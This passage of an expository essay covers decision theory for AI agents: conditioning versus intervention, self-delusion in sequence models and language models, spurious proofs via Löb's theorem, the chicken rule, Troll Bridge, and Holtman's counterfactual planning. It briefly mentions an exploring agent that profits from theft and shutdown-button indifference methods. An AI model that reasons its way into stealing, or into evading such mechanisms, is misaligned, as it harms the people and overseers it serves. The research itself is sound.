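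Causal theory also has trouble when agents have beliefs about their own choices. Kocurek, a causal theorist, describes a traveller in Damascus who learns from Death that he will die tomorrow. Death works from a book, written in advance, that reliably lists where each person will die. The traveller can stay and have a peaceful evening, or flee to Aleppo and spend the night exhausted. As he grows more confident that he will stay, Death is more likely to be waiting in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better. But once he leans towards Aleppo, the same reasoning favours Damascus. Treating each option as an intervention stops the imagined journey from counting as evidence about the book, but the traveller's actual belief about where he will go still counts.

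### Plans with several steps

A planner usually has to suppose a whole series of actions. Everitt and colleagues find two ways to extend evidential theory to a series. The agent can condition only on its next action, or on its entire remaining policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The two ways are equivalent in causal theory, because intervening on a later action gives no evidence about anything earlier.

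In the extended toxoplasmosis problem, an agent that conditions on its next action chooses differently from one that conditions on its policy. The agent can pay 4 to see a doctor, who tests for the parasite and removes it, or stay at home, where it may meet a kitten. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is infected, and being infected is as bad as paying 10. For an agent that would not pet the kitten anyway, the visit is therefore worth the fee whenever the probability of infection exceeds 0.4. An agent that conditions on its next action goes to the doctor. An agent that conditions on its policy notes that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is not infected, and stays at home.

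No kitten has appeared, and perhaps none will. Yet the agent has lowered its estimate of the probability of an actual illness because of how it would behave in an imagined encounter with one, so it skips a treatment that was worth paying for.

| Problem | Conditions on next action | Conditions on whole policy | Intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb's problem with a contract | refuses it, takes one box | refuses it, takes one box | signs it, takes one box |
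| Toxoplasmosis | does not pet | does not pet | pets |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | doctor, would not pet | no doctor, would not pet | doctor, would pet |

The contract costs $300,000 and binds the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs it before the predictor makes its prediction, since signing can still influence what goes into the box. It ends up with $700,000, while the evidential agents refuse and expect $990,000. (Newcomb's problem with visible boxes comes up in "When the agent itself may be the imagined one".)

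Everitt and colleagues require that an agent conditioning on a policy would still want to follow each part of its plan when the time came. Without this requirement, an agent that disliked rain could plan to do something wildly out of character whenever it rained. Rain would then be improbable given the plan, and the agent could choose the plan as if it prevented rain. The requirement rules this out because the strange action would usually not be the best one when it was actually raining.

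Intervention also has a weakness, because the causal agent's choices depend on which uncertainties the designer models as a hidden state and which as chance. If the designer merges all the hidden states into one, every observable probability stays the same, but the causal agent behaves like the agent that conditions on its next action. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainties to model as a hidden state.

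### Models that imitate an expert

The causal agent of Everitt and colleagues intervenes only on the action it is considering, and treats its past actions as evidence about the hidden state. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent should treat its past actions as interventions too. The two positions are compatible because the factor P(a | s) describes different behaviour in each. In the toxoplasmosis problem, it describes the agent's own behaviour. If the parasite makes the agent pet kittens, having petted one is a reason to see a doctor. The agents in *Shaking the foundations* learned the factor from somebody else's behaviour, so their own past actions are not evidence about the hidden state.

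These agents are sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. In a language model, the items are pieces of text. A developer trains such an agent on records of an expert at work, then has it choose each action at random, using the probabilities it assigns to what the expert would do next. It then predicts the next action from a history that includes the ones it has already chosen.

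Ortega and colleagues show what can go wrong with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each arrangement is equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The agent does not know, so its model gives each box a probability of one half, and it opens box 1, say. Conditioning on this action gives

P(prize in box 1 | opens box 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

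The agent is now certain that it will find the prize, and it would have been just as certain if it had opened box 2. If it treats its choice as an intervention instead, the probability of each arrangement stays at ½, which gives the correct chance of finding the prize, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Ortega and colleagues call the agent's error self-delusion. Their report opens with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks a fast-food system what is on the menu. The system says cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. It chose "cheeseburgers" at random from its predictions, then treated its own answer as evidence from someone who had seen the menu.

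An agent can still learn from what its action brings about. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the agent observes afterwards. Leaving out the rescaling, the two updates are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The second formula drops the evidence from the action and keeps the evidence from its result. Ortega and colleagues compared the two formulas on a bandit, a choice among slot machines ("arms") with unknown odds. The best of the five arms paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model pulled the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. They ran each method three times, for twenty pulls each. When the agent conditioned on its own pulls, it found the best arm in one run, settled on a wrong arm in another, and pulled a wrong arm nineteen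 times for five rewards in the third. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and ended on the best one in all three runs.

Six short runs are weak evidence, but arithmetic explains their results. When an agent mistakes its own pull for the expert's, it multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best, relative to any other given arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then gives no reward, those odds should fall to a third (0.25/0.75). Together the two updates double the odds, so the agent becomes more confident in an arm each time it pulls it and gets no reward.

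The same mistake affects planners that start from a goal. Such a planner supposes that it has succeeded and asks which action the expert would have taken on the way. A delivery agent that supposes "the parcel arrives by noon" finds that in every such record the pass was open and the driver took it, so it takes the pass. Choosing a goal is itself an action, as Ortega and colleagues point out, and it tells the agent nothing about the road. (Some indifference methods condition on the state of a shutdown button on purpose, a matter for "Acting on a premise the agent knows to be false".)

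Self-delusion can occur only when the expert knew something the agent does not. If the agent sees where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, and the difference is small if its observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Intervening also requires the right causal order. If somebody put the prize in whichever box the agent had opened, the agent would be right to be certain of winning.

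### Teaching a model to ignore its own choices

A sequence model has no separate causal graph to intervene on, so Ortega and colleagues build the distinction into training. The expert knows the hidden fact and stays available throughout. For observations, the model predicts what will happen, and the less probability it gave to what occurred, the larger the training penalty. Ortega and colleagues call this factual teaching.

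For actions, the model predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the model's penalty is −log P(the expert's action). The sequence continues from the model's action and leaves out the expert's. This is counterfactual teaching, because the error signal comes from an action that nobody took.

The method works because the model chooses its actions during training without knowing the hidden fact, so those actions carry no information about that fact beyond what the model had already observed. A model that took them as evidence would predict the expert badly, and training would penalize it. If the model is flexible enough to represent the answer and gets enough training, its predictions approach those of an agent that treats all its past actions as interventions and conditions on all its observations.

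This method requires an expert to be available during training. Ortega and colleagues regard training from recordings alone as an open problem. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would happen next. A recording that starts with box 2 can't fill the gap, since that expert may have opened box 2 because the prize was there. More data doesn't help, because the prize's hidden location affects every recording. Training a language model is harder still, because any phrase might come from the user or from the model. Training has to cover both cases, so a history of three two-valued items has 64 versions instead of 8.

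### Language models and their own earlier text

Chat systems usually mark which turns are the model's own, so the model has the information it needs to treat those turns differently. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often don't learn to use this information in training.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a table that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. They scored each new turn by whether the model had added the correct number to its previous total, so carrying an old error forward did not count as a new mistake. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Accuracy also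 fell somewhat over the turns when the history contained no errors, which shows a separate effect of length.

The researchers had written the inserted errors themselves, so the errors carried no information about how well the model could add. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text follows an error-filled history with more errors. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, the hidden fact would be the writer's competence, which the model infers from its own turns. Larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering were unaffected, perhaps because they work out each sum afresh. The difficulty of the step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models keep a written counter accurately where the running total fails, and attributes this to the counter only needing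 1 added each turn.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested how wrong answers to whole problems affected ten models on ten tasks. Either the user suggested a wrong answer, or one appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and nobody corrected it. With such mistakes in the conversation, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse in mathematics and 40% worse in coding. The inserted answer did not have to be one the model would have given. When a model always solved a spatial problem correctly, the researchers inserted a random whole number between 0 and 100, and in the multiple-choice tasks a random wrong option was enough to worsen performance.

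Only the second arrangement, in which the model treats its own earlier answer as evidence, is self-delusion. A user's suggestion is outside evidence, so the model should give it some weight, depending on how reliable the user is. The model should give its own earlier answer no weight beyond that of the reasons behind it. Repeating an answer does not add support for it when the source is the same, but an agent that conditions on its own outputs multiplies in the factor P(a | θ) every time. When Nam and colleagues raised the number of repeated mistakes from one to five, performance fell by at least another 14%.

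Their remedy resembles counterfactual teaching. They used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and inserted artificial mistakes earlier in the conversation. The reward depended only on the new answer, so copying the old one was not rewarded. In misleading conversations, these models did 43–60% better than models with the same training but no inserted mistakes. However, a model trained only with wrong earlier answers might learn to avoid them rather than give them no weight.

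A cruder remedy is to delete the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested this on real conversations with four models, three of them open reasoning models. Replacing all the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved answer quality with about an eighth of the text, partly because 36.4% of the users' messages made sense on their own. The paper also found errors and invented facts spreading from one reply to the next. But deletion removes too much when a message depends on a reply, as when a user writes "the second one is wrong." The formula for intervening likewise keeps the action in P(o | θ, a), because the agent needs it to interpret the response. The paper therefore proposes leaving out replies selectively.

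Results from experiments on hypothetical premises are less clear, and some show the opposite error. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gave models a short context that clashed with what they had learned and asked questions about it. One context placed Li Wei in Russia and Sergey in China. Asked who lived in Russia, Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, answered that Li Wei did not, because the name is Chinese, and concluded that neither man did. The model used general knowledge that it should have set aside under the supposition, much as the delivery agent used the three o'clock arrival when it supposed it took the pass. The models made more of these errors in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, the languages in which they recalled facts best.

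*Better Think Thrice* (2026) traces such failures to training data that contain almost only factual questions, so that a model learns what follows from true premises but has to guess what follows from false ones. That seems too simple, since the text that models learn from includes novels and thought experiments. According to the paper, a model answering a "what if" question has to notice that the premise has changed and then work out what follows. In Li Wei's case, the first step failed. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) looks for such failures in longer answers by having a language model break each answer into claims and map how they support one another. The map resembles a dependency record, but it is based on the wording of the finished answer, so it can miss a premise that the model used but did not mention.

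## Agents that prove things about their own choice

An agent can reason wrongly about a supposed action if it brings in a fact about its actual choice. When the delivery agent held its three o'clock arrival fixed and supposed that it took the pass, it concluded that the van would break down. An agent that knows its own program may also be able to prove that it takes the valley road, if that is what the program chooses. The supposition "I take the pass" then contradicts something the agent has proved, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

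The usual illustration is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write this as two short programs, one for the universe and one for the agent. The universe pays whatever the agent takes. The agent can read both programs, and it searches for a proof of a sentence of the form

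"if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y".

If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. If a long search finds no such proof, it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though the procedure looks like a roundabout way of taking the 10.

### Conditionals about actions not taken

The agent's sentences use the "if" of elementary logic, where "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose the agent does not take the 10. Then "if I take the 10, I get 10" is true, but so are "if I take the 10, I get 0" and "if I take the 10, I get a million". An agent that can prove it won't take the 10 can prove all three.

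A spurious proof is a proof that an action has a bad result, valid only because the agent does not take that action. Some spurious proofs are harmless. An agent that takes the 10 for good reasons may also prove that the 5 would have brought it nothing, without losing any money. A spurious proof is harmful when it leads the agent to reject the better action.

In the five-and-ten problem, two outcomes seem possible. The agent may find no spurious proof of "if I take the 10, I get 0" and take the 10, which makes the sentence false. Or it may find such a proof and take the 5, which makes the sentence true. Neither outcome involves a contradiction, so a theorem about provability is needed to show that the agent actually takes the 5.

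### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode sentences and proofs, so PA can express the claim that a sentence P has a proof in PA, which logicians write as □P.

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, where □P means "P is provable in PA", then PA proves P. Martin Löb published it in 1955. Bailitis explains in a talk on the theorem that it answers a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that are equivalent to the claim that they are themselves provable. Löb showed that all such sentences are provable.

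By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it already proves, even though the statement claims only that PA's proofs of P are reliable.

The proof uses a sentence L, built with Gödel's methods, that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose PA proves that if P is provable, then P is true. PA can then prove P as follows.

1. Suppose L is provable.
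2. Then it is also provable that L is provable, because PA can check the proof.
3. L and "L is provable" together give P, so P is provable.
4. If P is provable, then P is true. So P is true.
5. Dropping the supposition, if L is provable, then P.
6. That is L itself, so L now has a proof.
7. So L is provable, and by line 5, P.

The theorem also yields Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Let P be "0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "PA has no proof of 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

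### Why the agent takes the 5

Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent searches long enough to find the proof.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
4. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true.
6. Dropping the supposition, if P is provable, then P is true.
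7. Lines 1 to 6 use only the two programs, so PA can prove line 6.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. The agent finds this proof and takes the 5.

Line 6 correctly discharges the supposition in line 1, and P depends on no open premise, so checking its dependencies would reveal no error. P is also true. The agent's mistake is using "if I take the 10, I get 0" to predict what it would get by taking the 10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that further thought doesn't help, because the agent has made no logical error that it could discover.

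The derivation relies on four features of the agent. The agent knows its own program, so it can work out what it would do if it had a proof of P. It treats any "if" sentence it proves as a statement of what an action would lead to. It can show that it would find the proof of P. Finally, it takes the 5 if it finds that proof and the 10 if it doesn't.

An agent that treats the notes alike can still fail. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that tries possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, keeps the first one it can prove, and then takes the action with the highest payoff. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether PA proves a given sentence. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5. Then PA proves that it does not take the 10, and so that if it takes the 10, it gets 0. If the agent tries 0 first for the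 10, it keeps that value, compares it with 5, and takes the 5. In that case, Löb's theorem again implies that PA does prove that the agent takes the 5.

This argument works only if the agent knows its search order. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the actual payoffs and the first value it tries for each action. Leaving ties aside, his theorem implies that the agent takes the 5 exactly when the first value it tries for the 10 is lower than both 5 and the first value it tries for the 5. For example, an agent that first tries a value of 5 for the 5 and 0 for the 10 will take the 5.

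Looking for short proofs first helps in the simplest case. The agent needs only a few lines to prove from the universe's program that taking the 10 yields 10, so it finds that proof before any spurious one. But if the universe's program is needlessly long, even with the same payoffs, the genuine proof has to work through all of it, while a spurious proof gets hardly any longer. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the shortest proof is then spurious.

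The agent needs a way to suppose that it takes the 10 even though its program does not. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, an online essay, describes a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and later runs the code and finds that it outputs X. If the robot still believes that it could have taken Y, it has to imagine a world in which the same code outputs Y. This is a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be the case if a mathematical falsehood were true. An ordinary counterfactual, such as one about a dry match, describes a possible situation, but a program can't output something other than what it computes in any possible situation.

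### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that blocks the spurious proofs. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once. Otherwise, it looks for a payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest. Slepnev (2011) calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and others call it the chicken rule. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything.)

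In the example of the two notes, PA can prove from the universe's program alone that if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10. Suppose PA could also prove that if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0. The agent cannot get two different amounts, so PA would prove that it does not take the 10. The rule would then make the agent take the 10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, it cannot prove that taking the 10 yields 0, and the agent finds the true payoffs and takes the 10.

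Slepnev uses the same argument for Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs the agent's program to decide whether to fill the opaque box. PA proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. It proves no other payoff for either choice, so the agent takes one box.

The agent never carries out the rule's threat as long as PA is sound, meaning it proves only truths. But Slepnev's argument also needs the oracle. An earlier version searched for proofs up to a fixed length, and he objects that nothing in the universe's program determines what that length should be. A real theorem prover also fails to prove many consequences of what it has proved. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant gives the example of a prover that never proves "I take 5" but does prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The chicken rule checks only for the first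 sentence, but the second can complete a spurious proof just as well.

Benson-Tilsen also objects that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its program would keep the rule. Another objection is that the rule does not carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The natural version is "take any action that has probability 0", but in at least one framework this may only raise the action's probability to something infinitely small.

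He also proves that agents of his type need something like it. His own version starts the search for each action at a value higher than any possible payoff. If the agent could prove that it would not take the 10, it could prove that taking the 10 yields this impossible payoff, and so it would take the 10. Starting every search at or above the highest possible payoff is the only search order that guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs are. The result covers only agents that use an oracle and differ in their search order, so it does not rule out a different kind of agent.

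### Proof length

Another approach is to accept that spurious proofs exist and try to recognise them by their length. Garrabrant conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B would really happen if A were true. This is plausible because a spurious proof often requires deriving what the agent does, while a non-spurious one only requires deriving what the universe does with the action.

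*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this conjecture with two short programs. The agent can take action 1, which yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if not, or action 2, which yields 5. It takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

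1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0.
2. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
3. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10. So PA proves this.
4. PA can also retrace the agent's steps and prove that it takes action 1. So PA proves that the agent gets 10.
5. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
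6. By Gödel's result, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts line 2.

PA cannot prove the intuitive answer, that action 1 would yield 10. If it could, the agent would take action 1, and PA would prove both that the agent got 10 and that it got 0. When the agent's search has a length limit, PA can prove both the right conditional and the wrong one, but the wrong one has a far shorter proof. The length of that proof grows only with the logarithm of the limit, while any proof of the right one must be longer than the limit.

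The proof departs from the ordinary meaning of the counterfactual at line 3, which reasons from the agent's action back to the search that caused it, and from there to the consistency of arithmetic. An intervention would block the inference from the action to the search, because setting the action by hand leaves its causes unchanged. But according to the same post, nobody yet has a good equivalent of intervention for logic.

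*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture by choosing the premises more carefully. It adds as axioms both that the agent takes action 1 and that PA is consistent, which together contradict what PA can prove about the agent. It then scores each claim by how short its proof is compared with the proof of its negation. From these axioms, "the agent gets 10" follows directly from the universe's program, while "the agent gets 0" needs a longer proof that uses Gödel's result. The method therefore gives the right answer here, but a note at the top of the post reports a counterexample to the new version too. *Counterfactual Induction* turns proof-length counterfactuals into a formalism that gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but those answers may not be the ones an agent should act on.

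### Taking the other action now and then

An agent that uses probabilities can condition on taking the 10 instead of relying on the "if" of elementary logic, but if it is certain that it will take the 5, conditioning means dividing by zero. A common reply is that no agent is ever quite certain, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant answer that a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but doesn't make the result sensible. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it conditions on going right, it expects the other consequences of damaged circuits too, so it goes left without having learned anything about the right path.

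Random exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε, gives it better evidence. If the agent faces the two notes repeatedly and explores one time in a hundred, it sometimes takes the 10, receives 10, and stops believing that the 10 brings 0. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it can treat exploratory steps as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent switch to another action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which resembles the chicken rule.

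An action taken to explore may have a different result from the same action taken deliberately. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent may profit from stealing on an exploratory step, because the interviewer may not be able to predict the theft or may see no reason to punish a rare event. But if the agent's normal reasoning leads it to steal, the interviewer will see this in the code and reject the agent.

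The difference can be large, as in a coin game that Garrabrant describes. The agent and a predictor each pick heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. The predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not its pick. It picks heads if the agent's probability of heads is below one half, and tails otherwise. Suppose the agent picks heads only when it explores, 1% of the time. The predictor then always picks heads, so the agent wins every time it picks heads. If the agent concludes that heads is the winning choice and starts picking it 99% of the time, the predictor switches to tails, and the agent loses 99 games in 100.

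Exploration can also be harmful, because an agent that keeps trying actions at random will eventually try one it cannot undo, such as shutting itself off. Garrabrant considers an agent that almost never explores and learns instead by simulating the worlds in which its random numbers would have made it explore. But this works only if nobody else learns from those worlds. If the interviewer could also see the simulated theft, he might hold it against the agent in the real world.

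One reader of the same post suggested giving the 10 an infinitely small probability ε, hoping to keep the benefit without the risk, since the agent would never take it. A spurious proof would predict a payoff of 5 − 5ε, while the true payoff is 5 + 5ε, so the proof would no longer make itself true. Garrabrant replied with a case in which two copies of the agent each face the two notes, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even if the agent ignored any proof about its own choice, it might still prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the 5, which would give it a reason to take the 5 as well. The reader answered that the twin also has a tiny chance of exploring, so the agent cannot prove what the twin will do. This defence works only if the agent allows for the same randomness in every other copy of itself.

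### Bets on what would happen

An agent could also learn its counterfactuals from a market. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It simulates traders who bet on the statements, and uses the market prices as its probabilities. Traders who bet well gain influence over later prices. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen suggests telling the traders which action to assume before they bet. The market then produces a separate set of probabilities for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

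The scheme scores the traders only on their bets about the action the agent actually takes. If the market's initial estimate is that taking the 10 yields nothing, the agent takes the 5, and the traders who were wrong about the 10 lose nothing and can make the same bet the next day. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals and offers it as a baseline. Forcing the agent to take the 10 occasionally would expose the bad traders, but would bring back the problems with exploration.

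Better predictions would not settle which counterfactual is correct, because a probability distribution doesn't specify what to hold fixed. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* gives the example of someone who guesses heads when a coin lands tails. If she had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails. But if we hold fixed the fact that her guess differs from the coin, then the coin would have landed heads if she had guessed tails. A causal model rules out this second answer, since her guess does not affect the coin. A logical inductor gives only the joint probabilities, which are compatible with both answers.

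### Troll Bridge

An agent that uses the chicken rule or random exploration sometimes takes an action for a reason other than its consequences. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which an agent is punished for doing this. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion.

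| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| Agent does not cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes whichever action it can prove has the higher payoff, and by default it does not cross. It can reason in PA as follows.

1. Suppose I cross.
2. Suppose also that I can prove that crossing brings −10.
3. I cross only if I have proved that crossing brings something better.
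4. So I have proved two different payoffs for an action that I can also prove I take, and PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
6. Dropping both suppositions, if it is provable that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10.
7. By Löb's theorem, crossing brings −10.

The agent therefore stays off the bridge. That choice is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it would have to prove its own consistency to know that crossing was safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed, because the agent cannot know whether PA is consistent and so ought to be unsure what would happen.

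The certainty is harmful when the agent can weigh risks. Demski's second agent takes any action it assigns probability 0, which is the chicken rule again, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent gave an explosion probability q, the expected utility of crossing would be 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, so it should cross whenever q is below one half. But by the same argument from Löb's theorem, the agent concludes that crossing brings −10 for certain. Even if the utility of an explosion were only −0.000001, the agent would refuse to cross and give up a likely gain of 10.

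Exploration fails the same way if the troll also blows up the bridge on exploratory steps. The agent can prove that if crossing is provably bad, it would cross only by exploring or through the chicken rule, and the bridge would explode in either case. Demski also reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the argument and stops crossing.

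An agent that learns from rewards alone and proves nothing about itself may also avoid the bridge, if it only ever crosses on exploratory steps and so sees the bridge explode each time. But if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses deliberately and keeps doing so. The agents that reason about themselves end up refusing to cross, whatever they believed at the start.

Designers need the chicken rule, or something like it, to block the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but in Troll Bridge the rule supplies the "dumb reason" that makes the new proof work. Proof-length counterfactuals don't solve this, since Troll Bridge began as a counterexample to them.

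Some readers think the agent is right. One restates its reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge explodes. Demski answers with the example of a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she should leave the queen where it is. In later discussion, Demski conceded that a bad-looking move can be evidence of more bad moves to come if the player has an independent reason to think it bad. But he maintained that it is circular to call a move bad only because making it would show that the player plays badly. The agent that weighs risks has no independent reason to distrust the bridge.

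Another reader argues that the agent should reason differently from somebody watching it. An observer who knows the program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent is deciding whether to cross, so it should consider only what crossing would cause. This is the difference between conditioning and intervention, and Demski likewise compares the problem to the thought experiment in which a brain lesion causes both smoking and cancer. He has defended evidential decision theory in such cases, but admits that his defences do not work for Troll Bridge.

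### Reasoning about a different agent

The agent can avoid Löb's theorem if it does not reason about itself. To evaluate the 10, it puts a one-line program that always takes the 10 in its own place and works out what the universe pays. The answer is 10, and no fact about the agent's actual choice enters the calculation. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives the right values when the payoff depends only on the action. (The researcher Koen Holtman keeps what an agent has learned about itself out of its plan, a design that "Planning in a deliberately false world model" describes.)

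Benson-Tilsen wants agents that can recognise copies of themselves, so he does not adopt this method. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's program runs twice, once for the predictor and once for the actual choice. If the agent replaces only the second run, the contents of the box stay fixed and the agent takes both boxes. To see the advantage of taking one box, it has to replace both runs, so it must already know that the predictor is running a copy. A commenter on Slepnev's post points out that anyone who can find all the copies has already solved the problem.

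Other programs may also treat the stand-in differently than they would treat the agent. Suppose the agent's partner in a game reads source code and cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on the partner's. A one-line stand-in that always cooperates doesn't meet this condition. The agent therefore finds that the partner defects against every stand-in, so it defects too, even though the partner might have cooperated with its actual program.

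*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* proposes letting the agent's code vary along with its choice. If a robot with source code "A" takes X, then had it taken Y, it would have had different code and would have seen that code when it looked. This avoids having to imagine "A" outputting Y and makes the chicken rule unnecessary. In the comments, Demski objects that a world in which the agent has different code may differ in many other ways. He describes an agent that has learned over many rounds that going left earns more reward than going right. To evaluate going right, it imagines programs with a built-in exception, such as "go right if you have done so on at most a tenth of your turns". In some of the worlds that produce such odd programs, the rewards might be enormous, and the agent might keep going right because only the version of itself in such a world would do so. Demski admits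 that he is guessing how such an agent would reason. The author replies that it is stranger still to imagine a program that maximises reward and goes right anyway.

### A coarser model of oneself

People have no trouble taking the 10, and on one view agents could do it the same way. A person who wonders what would happen if she took the 5 uses a simplified model rather than a complete description of her brain. In that model, "I take the 5" is a single item that covers the movement of her hand and whatever went on in her head beforehand. She can set that item to true or false without contradicting anything else in the model. An agent that was good at building approximate models would then handle logical counterfactuals without a theory of them.

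Demski and Garrabrant agree that the question is easy for someone who thinks only about external consequences. Once she includes herself in her reasoning, she may reach absurd conclusions, such as that she would have to be blind to take the 5. This does no harm, because she takes the 10 anyway. A formal agent can reason the same way about taking the 10. It knows that it takes the 5, and it rejects the 10 because of equally absurd predictions. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something that researchers do not yet understand.

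A coarse model also protects the agent only while the model stays coarse. An agent that can examine its own program can fill in the missing detail. Greater accuracy helps in most tasks, but here it could bring back the spurious proof. The designer would need a reason for the agent to stop refining its model of itself at a particular point, and the view does not provide one.

It also doesn't settle which facts belong in the single item. In Garrabrant's problem with the twins, one simplified model treats both twins' choices as a single item, so taking the 10 brings 10 and taking the 5 brings 5. Another treats the other twin's choice as a separate fact, fixed at 5, so taking the 10 brings nothing. Both models are coarse and free of contradiction, but an agent would take the 10 under the first and the 5 under the second.

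## Planning in a deliberately false world model

A designer can also choose in advance where an agent's model will be wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes agents that learn about one world, plan in a second world that differs from it in a chosen respect, and carry out the planned action in the first. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning and proposes it as a way to build safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving.

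### Two games of dice

Holtman starts with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. He draws it as a diagram with an arrow from each die to the score, and a rule above each node that determines its value. Then he copies the diagram and changes one rule, so that the red die has a 6 on every side. The first diagram, f, describes the factual world, and the second, c, describes a counterfactual one.

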